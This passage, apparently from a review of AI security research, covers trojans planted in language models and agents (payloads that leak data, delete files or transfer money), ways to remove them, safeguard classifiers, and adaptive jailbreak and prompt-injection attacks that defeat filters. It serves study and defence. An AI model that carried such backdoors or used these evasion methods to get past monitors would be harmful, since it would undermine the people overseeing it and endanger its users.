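| Random string | 83.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Writing style | 92.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

In the random-string test, BEEAR cut the model's usefulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10, while the dummy method slightly raised it. The researchers who invented the dummy method ran this comparison, and they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Still, the gap for writing styles is large enough to suggest that training against internal attacks works better on some trojans than others.

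The dummy trojan's payload must roughly match that of the real trojan. A dummy that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. A developer who can't guess the payload would have to plant several dummies, which could require more training and damage the model. Iwahana and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the defence and design a trojan to change the model's activations in an unusual way.

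Bouger and colleagues found that removing one trojan can sometimes disable others with different payloads. They worked with six models, each containing up to eight trojans that switched the language, changed the sentiment, changed the text to upper or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence. They removed one trojan at a time and tested the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French trojan, as did removing either case trojan. The fixed-sentence trojans mostly still worked after the others were removed.

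To explain this pattern, they measured how much each removal changed every component of the model, using prompts with the trigger of the trojan they were tracking. If sᵢ(k) is the average change to component k from one removal and sⱼ(k) the change from another, the distance between the two is

D = Σ |sᵢ(k) − sⱼ(k)|, summed over every component k

A trojan usually stopped working once removing a different trojan had changed the model in nearly the same way as removing the first one directly would have. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the distance between the two changes and the trojan's remaining success rate averaged 0.93. This distance helps explain the result, but a developer facing an unknown trojan could not compute it without the trigger. All the triggers were strings of three uncommon words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern.

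### Removing trojans from assistants that use tools

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of when this approach fails. The researchers ran 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter assistant that uses tools, with payloads that included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. They treated the first trojan as unknown, planted a second with a different trigger and payload, and then trained the assistant to behave normally when the second trigger appeared.

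Planting the second trojan by itself erased the first in about 56 percent of cases. The first trojan survived intact in 15 cases and partially in 10. In another 19, the old trigger set off the new payload. For example, if the publisher had planted a second trojan that makes the assistant recite a poem, "marmalade" would now produce the poem instead of a spoiler. The first trojan never survived intact when both triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names.

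Removing the second trojan then reduced the first trojan's remaining success rate to below 5 percent in 35 of 40 runs. This happened more often when the researchers trained the assistant to continue with the user's task (21 of 22) than when they trained it to acknowledge the trigger and decline the malicious action (14 of 18).

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several trojans at once. When a model contained two to four, planting another erased each of them only about 36 percent of the time. Even so, when the researchers used an original trojan's trigger to remove it directly, another trojan fell below 5 percent in 52 of 60 measurements. These results come from one model and one set of tasks, but they show that a developer can't assume a trojan is gone just because a removal method usually works.

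Other methods from 2026 are designed to isolate the damage. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) describes one that adds modules to the model during fine-tuning and steers any malicious behaviour into one of them, which the developer then switches off. In most tests, it cut attack success from 100 percent to between 0 and 10 percent. Another method, which requires no further training, removes suspicious directions from the small set of parameters that fine-tuning added. It reduced attack success from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent.

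### Switching trojans off by steering

Steering would take less computation than retraining, since it changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves the parameters alone. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested steering on 16 models that contained trojans and had up to 8 billion parameters. They were worried about "abliterated" models, from which somebody has removed the refusal direction. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have the word in their names. Each differs from its original, so a trojan planted during the removal would be hard to notice.

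Harabor and colleagues used the questions from Anthropic's probe experiment to find a direction in the activations, then pushed the activations along it. This worked no better than pushing them in random directions, although Anthropic's probes had detected active trojans almost perfectly. So a direction can reveal that a trojan is active without giving any control over it. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model would not know the trigger. No single push disabled the trojans in a whole family of models without breaking the models. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage, because a steered model may still pick the right option while its written answers get worse.

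### Removed or only hidden?

A model that has stopped misbehaving may still contain much of what it learned. After Huang and colleagues removed a trojan from one assistant, the assistant handled the original trigger normally, but its middle layers still showed traces of recognising it. They trained three other models to acknowledge a trigger and decline the malicious action, and in those models recognition of the trigger stayed at 100 percent.

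The same problem affects unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to a model's knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then repeatedly trained the model on two examples of the forgotten text. On average, this restored 74.7 percent of the lost test performance after ordinary unlearning and 59.9 percent after unlearning with activation attacks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied public models that had gone through unlearning and found that most of the methods appeared to hide cybersecurity knowledge through mechanisms that resembled backdoors. Training meant to make a model safer may therefore produce something like a trojan.

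If trojans behave like knowledge a model has been trained to forget, a little further training might bring back one that a developer thought was gone. This is a guess by analogy, but it is a reason to test a cleaned model again after any fine-tuning.

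## How well do filters around the model work?

Since retraining can leave a weakness in place, developers also put filters around the assistant. Most of these are safeguard classifiers, which estimate how likely a request or response is to be harmful and block it if the estimate is too high. The best ones stop most known jailbreaks with little extra computing, though they also block some harmless requests. Whether they stop trojans is much less certain, because few researchers have checked.

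### Layers of screening

Filters can act at several points. The publisher from the earlier examples could add an input filter to check each reader's message before the assistant answered. An output filter would check the answer as the assistant wrote it, and cut it off if it began to reveal an ending. Other filters could check the assistant's activations or, in a reasoning model, the text it writes before answering. The publisher could also review whole conversations and accounts for patterns that no single message shows. Anthropic describes a similar combination of refusal training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026.

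A separate filter can help because, unlike the assistant, it doesn't have to follow the user's instructions. A request for a cheerful opening may get the assistant to name the colonel's killer, but the output filter still receives the killer's name. The attacker therefore needs a prompt that defeats both. If an attack gets past refusal 20 percent of the time and past the filter 10 percent of the time, and the two failures are independent, it succeeds

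0.2 × 0.1 = 2 percent

of the time. Real failures are not fully independent, because a prompt that confuses one language model may well confuse another.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) measured how much a second filter adds. It tested combinations of 15 defences against five attacks chosen from 19. Each attack had between 5 and 80 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. On two older models, one input filter cut attack success by an average of 79.9 percent and another by 54.0 percent. Using both cut it by 86.7 percent, less than the cut of about 91 percent (1 − 0.201 × 0.46) expected if the filters missed attacks independently.

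Luo and Han then tried their three recommended combinations on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and attack success fell by 85 to 100 percent. The filters also blocked between 1.2 and 8.0 percent of 250 harmless prompts, none of which the models had refused when unfiltered. The prompts came from a test of over-refusal, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower. A more serious limitation is that they chose their attacks by how well these worked on unprotected models, while an attacker who knew about the filters would design attacks against them.

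### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer first writes a "constitution", a set of rules for what the filters should allow and block. For example, the filters should allow explanations of the properties of household chemicals but block help with acquiring restricted ones. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers that cover each rule. Software translates and rephrases these examples and adds known kinds of jailbreak, and the developer trains the filters on the results. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples.

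As the assistant writes, the output filter estimates at each token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once that estimate passes a threshold. This lets users start reading before the answer is finished.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten weapons-related questions. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody submitted a jailbreak that produced answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

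Partial success helps an attacker less if a dangerous project needs many correct answers in a row. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60 percent chance of a good answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Sharma and colleagues make this argument with a model that also gives credit for partial answers. The argument assumes that the steps are independent, and a knowledgeable attacker could fill some gaps from other sources.

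Anthropic then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. On jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of the filters' training, the success rate fell from 86 percent without the filters to less than 5 percent with them. The filters increased refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. False alarms were more common on questions about chemistry. These figures come from automated tests, whereas people spent their thousands of hours of attacks on the prototype, which refused nearly half of its traffic.

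### Cheaper filters

Later testing exposed a weakness in using separate filters for inputs and outputs. If a reader asks who killed the colonel and the assistant replies "the one with the limp", a filter that receives only the reply cannot identify it as a spoiler. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which checks each part of the answer together with the question. This filtering used about 50 percent more compute.

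To cut the cost, they put a cheap filter in front of the expensive one. The cheap filter checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, so a false alarm at this stage costs a little computing but doesn't block anyone. The average cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + s · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive filters and s is the share of exchanges that the cheap one passes on. In their first version, the cheap filter cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on 10 percent of exchanges. With c₂ = 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, most of it from the cheap filter.

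A probe on the assistant's own activations then replaced the first filter. The assistant computes these activations anyway, so c₁ is close to zero. The probe passed 5.5 percent of exchanges on for further checking, which reduces the compute to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure.

The probe gives each token t a score

z(t) = w · a(t) + b

where a(t) is the list of activations from every layer, and w and b are learned in training. A positive score points to harm. Training such a probe is harder than it looks, because the training labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two readers begin with the same innocent question about the colonel, and only one goes on to get a spoiler. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50–50 on the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful.

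Cunningham and colleagues solved this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighting each position in the training loss in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. If the average is −3 in the opening and 2 at the spoiler, the spoiler counts about 148 times (e⁵) as much. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the system combines the probe's score with the more compute-intensive filter's score to make the final decision. This worked better than combining two filters that both read text, apparently because the probe and the text filter shared fewer mistakes than two text filters did. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons-related questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

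| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are large and well established. The security gain is less certain because it is estimated from very few successful attacks. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in the final system. If that system had been as easy to break as the oldest one, they would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. The gain is also uncertain because the testers' questions and rewards changed between rounds.

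Paid testers may not be the most capable attackers either. They found no universal jailbreak for the system in the third row, but experts outside the reward programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The safety margin

Every filter needs a threshold, and a developer can deliberately set it low enough to block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the range of such requests the safety margin and says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

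With a larger margin between its blocking threshold and the scores of truly harmful requests, a filter catches more of the harmful requests it scores too low. The margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, truly harmful ones score at least 80, and a jailbreak lowers any score by 30. A harmful request that scores 90 drops to 60, which gets it past a threshold of 70 but not one of 40. At the lower threshold, the jailbreak helps only with requests that originally scored below 70, which were not truly harmful. A universal jailbreak would have to lower scores by more than the margin across many kinds of request.

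In cybersecurity, Anthropic intends to block work that mainly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as developing ways to exploit a flaw. As a safety margin, the filters also block a large fraction of lower-risk tasks, such as scanning public systems, and they sometimes block ordinary debugging. After Amazon researchers reported a way past the filters, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged routine coding requests more often.

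The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. The company judged that it would otherwise have had to delay the release by weeks or months.

When the filters block a request, Fable 5 usually passes it to a less capable Claude model and tells the user, instead of refusing. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. The filters affected some users much more than others, since a novelist might never notice them and a biologist could hardly use the model at all. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because of the filters, and on one coding benchmark the filters diverted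 every task.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85 percent. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model was still unsuitable for professional biology research. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promises that the next version's cybersecurity filters will cause about 60 percent fewer interruptions in an average coding session, partly because users may now search for software flaws. Anthropic says these filters are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. Vetted professionals can apply for a version with fewer restrictions.

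Fable 5 has, however, been hard to jailbreak. Participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing before launch, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. At the end of June, Anthropic judged that every reported jailbreak had reached only minor behaviour, mostly inside the margin. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its judgement is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak.

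### Watching many queries together

In February 2026, UK AISI reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. Against Anthropic's classifiers, the attack scored an average of 68 percent on unseen harmful biology questions, using 660,000 queries at a cost of about $330. Against OpenAI's filter, it scored an average of 75.6 percent, using 800,000 queries at a cost of about $210. Because the attack needs so many queries, the institute advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across queries as well as judging each one alone.

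Repeated alarms from one account can be strong evidence of misuse even when each alarm is weak evidence. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one honest request in 2,000. Someone who sends 2,000 honest requests a month will set it off once a month on average, and the chance of ten or more false alarms in a month is about one in nine million. An account with hundreds of flags is very unlikely to belong to an ordinary user with bad luck. But false alarms cluster. A toxicologist might set off dozens in a week, so someone still has to read the account's requests.

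UK AISI ran its attack on accounts that were exempt from bans. On a normal account, the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban, so the dollar figures leave out one of the main obstacles a real attacker would face. The attack also took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with the institute's help. Anthropic and OpenAI have added defences against it.

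This kind of monitoring requires the developer to keep records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. After complaints, the company designed a system that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure. None of these measures protects an open-weight model, which anyone can run without them.

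### Do filters catch trojans?

An output filter can block harmful text regardless of why the model produced it. If a jailbreak backdoor makes an assistant explain how to build a weapon, the text is similar to what a jailbreak would produce, and the filter should be about as likely to block it. This is probably the best protection that filters offer against trojans, but it covers only payloads that look harmful.

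Input filters have less evidence to detect, because the trigger can be any harmless word. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Token by Token, Compromised*, planted trojans in models that generate both pictures and text. When a user's request contained a common word such as "cool", the model added a brand or political symbol to the picture and promoted it in the text. An input filter that looks for harmful requests would have no basis for flagging such a prompt, because nothing in it is harmful.

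Some filters flag odd wording rather than harmful meaning. They measure the input's perplexity, which is high when the text is hard to predict. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) reports that this works against triggers that are single strange words, but not against triggers that consist of a natural sentence or a grammatical structure. An ordinary word like "marmalade" would also pass easily. The survey also describes a defence that makes the model write out its reasoning and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. This relies on the trojan going straight from trigger to payload without any reason, but a trojan could corrupt the reasoning too.

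The most direct test is *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which Boisvert, Puri and colleagues trained small open-weight models to use tools for customer service and web browsing. They planted trojans that sent the user's confidential information to an attacker's server, and these worked more than 80 percent of the time when the trigger was present. Four guardrail models, which are filters that other developers had built to screen assistants, failed to detect or prevent the theft, as did a method that inspects the model's weights. Boisvert and colleagues found that every defence they tried either failed to reduce the attack's success or depended too much on context and raised too many false alarms to be practical.

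Tool-using assistants often have good reasons to send data elsewhere, such as updating a customer's record or logging an error. A filter that checks a single action can't easily determine whether the user wanted it. Deliberately insecure code is similarly hard to identify, because programmers make the same mistakes by accident. The Constitutional Classifiers probably wouldn't help with either, since Anthropic trained them to recognise content related to weapons.

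Boisvert and colleagues planted their trojans only in small models, so their results don't show how well the filters around the largest commercial assistants would work. A company could also restrict what an assistant can do, which doesn't require recognising a trojan. If the assistant can contact only approved servers, it can't send a password to an unknown one. But the same researchers point out that a trojan could still delete data, change permissions or send confidential material through an approved email account.

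## Why do defences fail to carry over to new attacks and other models?

Most of the retraining methods and filters described so far did well in their inventors' tests. Each test covered only certain attacks, kinds of bad behaviour and models, and a defence can fail when any of these changes. Suppose the publisher trains its assistant to refuse crossword clues that ask for spoilers. A reader might still get a spoiler with a new attack, such as asking for a limerick. The training also would not stop a different bad behaviour, such as insulting readers. If the publisher switches to another model, it may have to repeat the training.

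### Attacks designed against the defence

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed set of attacks published before the defence existed. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to re-test 12 defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

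In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposes an input, sends it to the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to propose a better input. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Only two of the 12 defences are meant to stop jailbreaks. One is circuit breakers, the 2024 training method that acts on a model's activations. A reinforcement learning attack, with 32 sessions of five tries for each request, succeeded against it on 100 percent of a standard set of harmful requests. The other, RPO, adds optimised text to every prompt, and the same kind of attack succeeded against it on 98 percent.

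The other ten defences are meant to stop prompt injection. For one of them, MetaSecAlign, the originally reported attack success rate was 2 percent, and the adaptive attack raised this to 96 percent. The table covers seven more, tested on an assistant that uses tools for office work and travel. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the test. The search attack could use up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios.

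| Added defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
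| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so testing only that attack on that model would have made every defence in the table look perfect. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard did best against the search attack, but the assistant completed far fewer ordinary tasks with it.

The researchers gave the search the confidence scores of the four filters in the table (Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor), which a customer would not normally have. People did even better with less information. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them.

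Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make the assistant plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. The attack would have failed against these defences in most scenarios, because text that arrives after the plan is made can't change the plan. Such defences don't need to recognise an attack, but they suit only tasks that the assistant can plan in advance.

### A rule that nobody can dispute

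Some of these failures could be due to the difficulty of defining harmful output. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) removed that difficulty by using the unambiguous rule that the model must never write the word "purple".

Researchers used preference training to teach three models with 7 billion parameters to avoid the word "purple" when answering questions that invite it, such as what colour red and blue make. The trained models avoided the word on all 285 test questions. The researchers then used GCG to search for suffixes that would make the models write it. With these suffixes added, the models avoided the word at most 3.5 percent of the time.

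Next, the researchers trained the models to resist ten of the suffixes. The retrained models also resisted ten new suffixes that had been optimised against the earlier versions. But when the researchers optimised suffixes against the retrained models, the models avoided the word between 0 and 8.7 percent of the time. Rephrasing each question before the model received it stopped nearly all the original suffixes, but this defence also failed once the attack allowed for the rephrasing.

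Training did make the attack harder. For one model, the search originally needed 100 steps to find a 20-token suffix. After both rounds of training, it needed 2,300 steps and a 300-token suffix.

If the goal is to stop a model from saying "purple", a filter that rejects any answer containing the word works for every prompt. Real harms rarely have such a simple test, so an output filter for them is only as good as its definition of harm.

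### A trojan designed to survive removal

Attackers can also adapt to methods for removing trojans. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a jailbreak backdoor to survive later safety training and planted it in eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often this backdoor and a conventional one worked on Llama 3.1 8B, over 208 harmful requests that contained the trigger.

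| Treatment | Conventional trojan | Persistent trojan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Renewed safety training | 0.0% | 98.1% |
| BEEAR (training against internal attacks) | 0.5% | 97.6% |
| CROW (training for consistency between layers) | 7.2% | 96.6% |
| Pruning (removing less important parameters) | 74.0% | 100.0% |
| A different way of choosing tokens | 88.5% | 99.5% |
| Storing the parameters less precisely | 97.1% | 99.5% |

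Without the trigger, the model complied with 1.4 percent of harmful requests. A detector that looks for triggers in prompts caught none of the triggered requests at a false positive rate of 5 percent. Renewed safety training also failed on three larger models, where the trojan still worked on 86.5 to 95.7 percent of requests.

More aggressive treatment removed the trojan from Llama 3.1 8B but damaged the model. Increasing the safety training from three passes over the data to seven cut the attack success rate from 98.1 to 4.3 percent. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 47.2 percent before treatment to 42.3 percent after three passes and 38.1 percent after seven. Pruning half the parameters cut the attack success rate to 0.9 percent and the test score to 21.8 percent.

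The researchers did not try planting and removing a dummy trojan, the method that worked best in Iwahana and colleagues' experiments. They also did not test a separate output filter, which could still block the harmful answer. The experiment therefore shows that this trojan can survive common treatments of the model, but not that it would get past all of a company's safeguards.

A trojan can also survive one defence but not another. Zhang and colleagues tested a public model containing a trojan like those in *Sleeper Agents*, the 2024 experiment in which safety training failed to remove trojans. Renewed safety training lowered the trojan's success rate only from 93.2 to 92.0 percent, but BEEAR and pruning each reduced it to zero.

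### The same defence against a different payload

A defence that works against one kind of bad behaviour may fail against another, even in the same model. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) planted trojans in Llama 2 7B, each with one of two payloads. One payload made the model refuse harmless requests, and the other made it comply with harmful ones. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after each of six defences, averaged over five ways of planting the trojan.

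| Defence | Refusing harmless requests | Complying with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Storing the parameters less precisely | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| A different way of choosing tokens | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |

The paper's table of defences lists a starting rate of 96.1 percent for the jailbreak backdoors, but those figures duplicate the results for another payload. The main results put the starting rate at 84.2 percent, and against that baseline five of the six defences had essentially no effect.

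Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model to remove a trojan may weaken its safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because pruning the model and storing its weights at lower precision involve no fine-tuning and did no better. A fixed response is also probably easier to suppress than a varied one. A refusal trojan produces much the same sentence every time, so a defence only has to make that sentence less likely. A jailbreak backdoor produces a different answer to each request, and answering requests is what the model normally does.

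The way the researchers measured success also exaggerates the gap. The original model, with no trojan, complied with 26.3 percent of the harmful requests that contained a trigger but refused only 0.2 percent of the harmless ones. Even a perfect defence would therefore leave a rate of about 26 percent for the jailbreak backdoors. By that standard, CleanGen removed

(84.2 − 42.2) / (84.2 − 26.3) ≈ 73 percent

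of their effect, which is much better than the table suggests.

### Why jailbreaks transfer between models

A jailbreak transfers if it was made for one model and also works on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied why this happens, using 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They sent each model 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, and collected ten answers to each prompt.

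They also measured how similarly the models represent ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in a given model. They then compared these lists of neighbours between models:

S = number of neighbours on both models' lists / number on at least one list

with both counts added up over all the prompts. If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, S = 50/150, or 0.33.

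The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was clearest among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Similar models often come from the same developer and share training data, so this correlation doesn't prove that similar representations cause transfer. The researchers therefore trained three models to imitate harmless answers from a model in another family. In one pair, S rose from 0.28 to 0.42, an increase from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours in every 100. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more likely to work on the model it had imitated. This fits the suggestion that GCG suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs.

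Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not only gaps in safety training. The imitation experiment is good evidence that shared representations matter, but it doesn't rule out gaps in safety training, because models that represent text similarly may also generalise from safety training in similar ways.

Jailbreaks can also transfer between models of very different sizes. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, a 2026 paper, describes a jailbreak made for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that also produced an unsafe answer from a 125-million-parameter model. This is weak evidence by itself, because the small model was not a safety-trained assistant. But if such transfer is common, a developer could try each prompt on a small model first and block the ones that produce harmful answers.

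Attacks do not reliably transfer between models, however. Luo and Han gave one published attack 15 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. It succeeded on every request with Llama 3 but on only 2 percent with the older Llama 2. Suffixes from GCG succeeded on 99 percent of requests with GPT-3.5 but on 2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, less than the 5 percent that succeeded without a suffix.

### Why defences may not transfer

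A defence can depend on details that differ between models. A probe, for example, is fitted to one model's activations, so it is not useful on a model with different activations. Latent adversarial training likewise depends on the choice of layer and the size of the internal attack.

Thresholds can also stop working when a developer updates a model. Suppose a probe's scores for harmless and harmful prompts are normally distributed with means of 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the publisher blocks any prompt that scores above 3. The probe catches 84 percent of harmful prompts and flags 0.13 percent of harmless ones. If an update lowers every score by 1, the probe catches only 50 percent of harmful prompts. If the update instead raises every score by 1, the probe flags 2.3 percent of harmless ones. The probe still separates the two groups as well as before in both cases, so the publisher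 only needs to reset the threshold, but it has to notice the change first.

Few studies seem to have tested this problem directly, but an attack that steers a model's activations is also hard to carry over to other models. Li and colleagues found that no single steering strength was best for every model, so an attacker would have to tune it for each one.

A defence can also depend on the chat format, the markers developers normally insert to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Kim and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 to resist suffixes, and it did so surprisingly well when the search for suffixes used the chat format from training. Without the format, the search found suffixes that made the model avoid "purple" only 7.7 percent of the time. A commercial service adds the format itself, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

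Results for several other defences also varied between models. MELON, for example, runs the assistant a second time to check whether hidden instructions caused its actions. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, it cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1 to 0.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, but the share rose from 1.9 to 2.4 percent for GPT-5 with low reasoning effort. Each comparison covers one scenario and participants of very different skill, so the small increase may mean nothing, but the large benefit for Gemini did not carry over to GPT-5.

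Zhang and colleagues found that CROW cut the success rate of a conventional jailbreak backdoor to 7.2 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, but Li and colleagues found that a similar backdoor still worked 81.8 percent of the time on Llama 2 7B despite CROW. The two groups planted their trojans differently, so the choice of model may not be the only reason for the gap. RPO did badly even against non-adaptive attacks. Luo and Han found that it reduced the success of five such attacks on two older models by an average of only 2.2 percent. The text it adds may suit only the models and attacks used to optimise it.

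### Theoretical limits

Some researchers have tried to prove that certain defences can never be complete. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P = w P₋ + (1 − w) P₊

Here P is the probability that the model gives to a text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good components, and w is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Safety training makes w small. A prompt changes the weights, because text that the bad component would be more likely to produce shifts the model towards that component. In a simplified version of their argument, each sentence of such text multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by e^β, where β measures how different the two components are. After n sentences, the odds are

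[w / (1 − w)] × e^(βn)

Suppose w is one in a million and β is 2. The odds of bad behaviour are about even after seven sentences and nearly 500 to 1 in favour after ten. If more safety training makes bad behaviour a million times rarer, cutting w to one in a trillion, the attacker needs only twice as many sentences, 14, to reach even odds.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that if a model has any probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out. The proof requires that the behaviour belong to a component of the model with non-zero weight that stays sufficiently different from the rest, and that the model accept a long enough prompt. With further assumptions, they show that a protective system prompt can't guarantee safety.

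It is uncertain how well real models fit these assumptions. Prompts built with the method made LLaMA models misbehave, and many-shot jailbreaking also becomes more effective as the prompt gets longer. But in the simplified mixture, the negative log-probability of bad behaviour initially falls by the same amount with each sentence, whereas Anil and colleagues measured a power law. The mixture is therefore at best a rough description of real models. The theorem also applies only to the model, so a separate filter could still block the answer.

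Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove limits on filters as well. For some models, no fast input filter can block the harmful prompts without also blocking harmless ones. Their main proof hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. A model with enough computing time could solve the puzzle and find the request, while a much faster filter could not tell the puzzle from a harmless prompt.

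This proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide the puzzles, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't use the model's internal computations. It also concerns a model built for the purpose, so it doesn't show that any existing assistant has this weakness. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, a slower filter fails too, as long as it can't break standard cryptography. That case resembles the undetectable trojans that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

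Ball and colleagues have a similar result for output filters, but it matters only when harm is hard to judge. Their example is a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain customers. If harm is easy to recognise, as in the Purple Problem, a filter can reject the output.

They conclude that filters outside a model can't guarantee safety, whereas Angell and colleagues recommend more work on such filters. The two positions are compatible, since a filter can stop many attacks on existing models without stopping every possible attack on every possible model. The proof also doesn't cover filters that use the model's activations, like the probe in Anthropic's newer system.

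### Raising the cost of an attack

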